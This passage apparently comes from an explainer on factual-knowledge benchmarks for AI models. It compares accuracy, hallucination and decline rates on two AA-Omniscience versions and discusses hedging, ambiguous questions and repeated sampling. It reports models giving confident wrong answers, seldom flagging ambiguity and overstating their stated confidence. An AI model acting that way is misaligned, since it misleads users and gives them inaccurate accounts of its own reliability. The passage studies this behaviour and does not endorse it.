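At launch, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported 39 percent accuracy for both xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, but hallucination rates of 64 percent for Grok 4 and 81 percent for GPT-5. Artificial Analysis reported 57 percent accuracy for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and, in a slightly earlier ranking, 55 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The newsletter writer karozieminski quotes hallucination rates of 86 percent for GPT-5.5 and 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

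Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. The table gives the three outcomes calculated from these figures, and the last column includes partial answers.

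| Version and model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| First version: GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| First version: GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| First version: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22–23% | 22–23% |
| Version 1.1: Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Version 1.1: Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |

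GPT-5.5 was only two percentage points more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but made about 14 more errors per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 gave about nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones.

Even so, Fable may not know more than Carbon. A model that declines also misses questions it would have guessed correctly. If Carbon had answered the 37 percent of questions it declined and got a quarter of them right, its accuracy would also have been 68 percent. Accuracy understates the knowledge of cautious models, so a weak relation between loss and accuracy among finished assistants could come partly from differences in how often they decline. Testers could reduce this problem by also running a version of the test in which models must answer every question.

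### Hedged answers and repeated answers

A model can also answer while expressing doubt. SimpleQA still counts such an answer as wrong if it contradicts the reference, although a reader might take the doubt as a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their correct ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but 40.2 percent of the answers without a hedge were wrong too.

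Models also rarely warned readers about ambiguous questions. When a question didn't specify which person or thing it was about, the models' answers were wrong 52 percent of the time. The models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first in only 27 of 471 such answers.

How often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question is a better guide to when it should decline than the confidence it states. Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that more frequent answers were more often correct. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. A developer could withhold infrequent answers, which would reduce errors without changing the model's loss. This would also withhold some correct answers and require much more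 computation.
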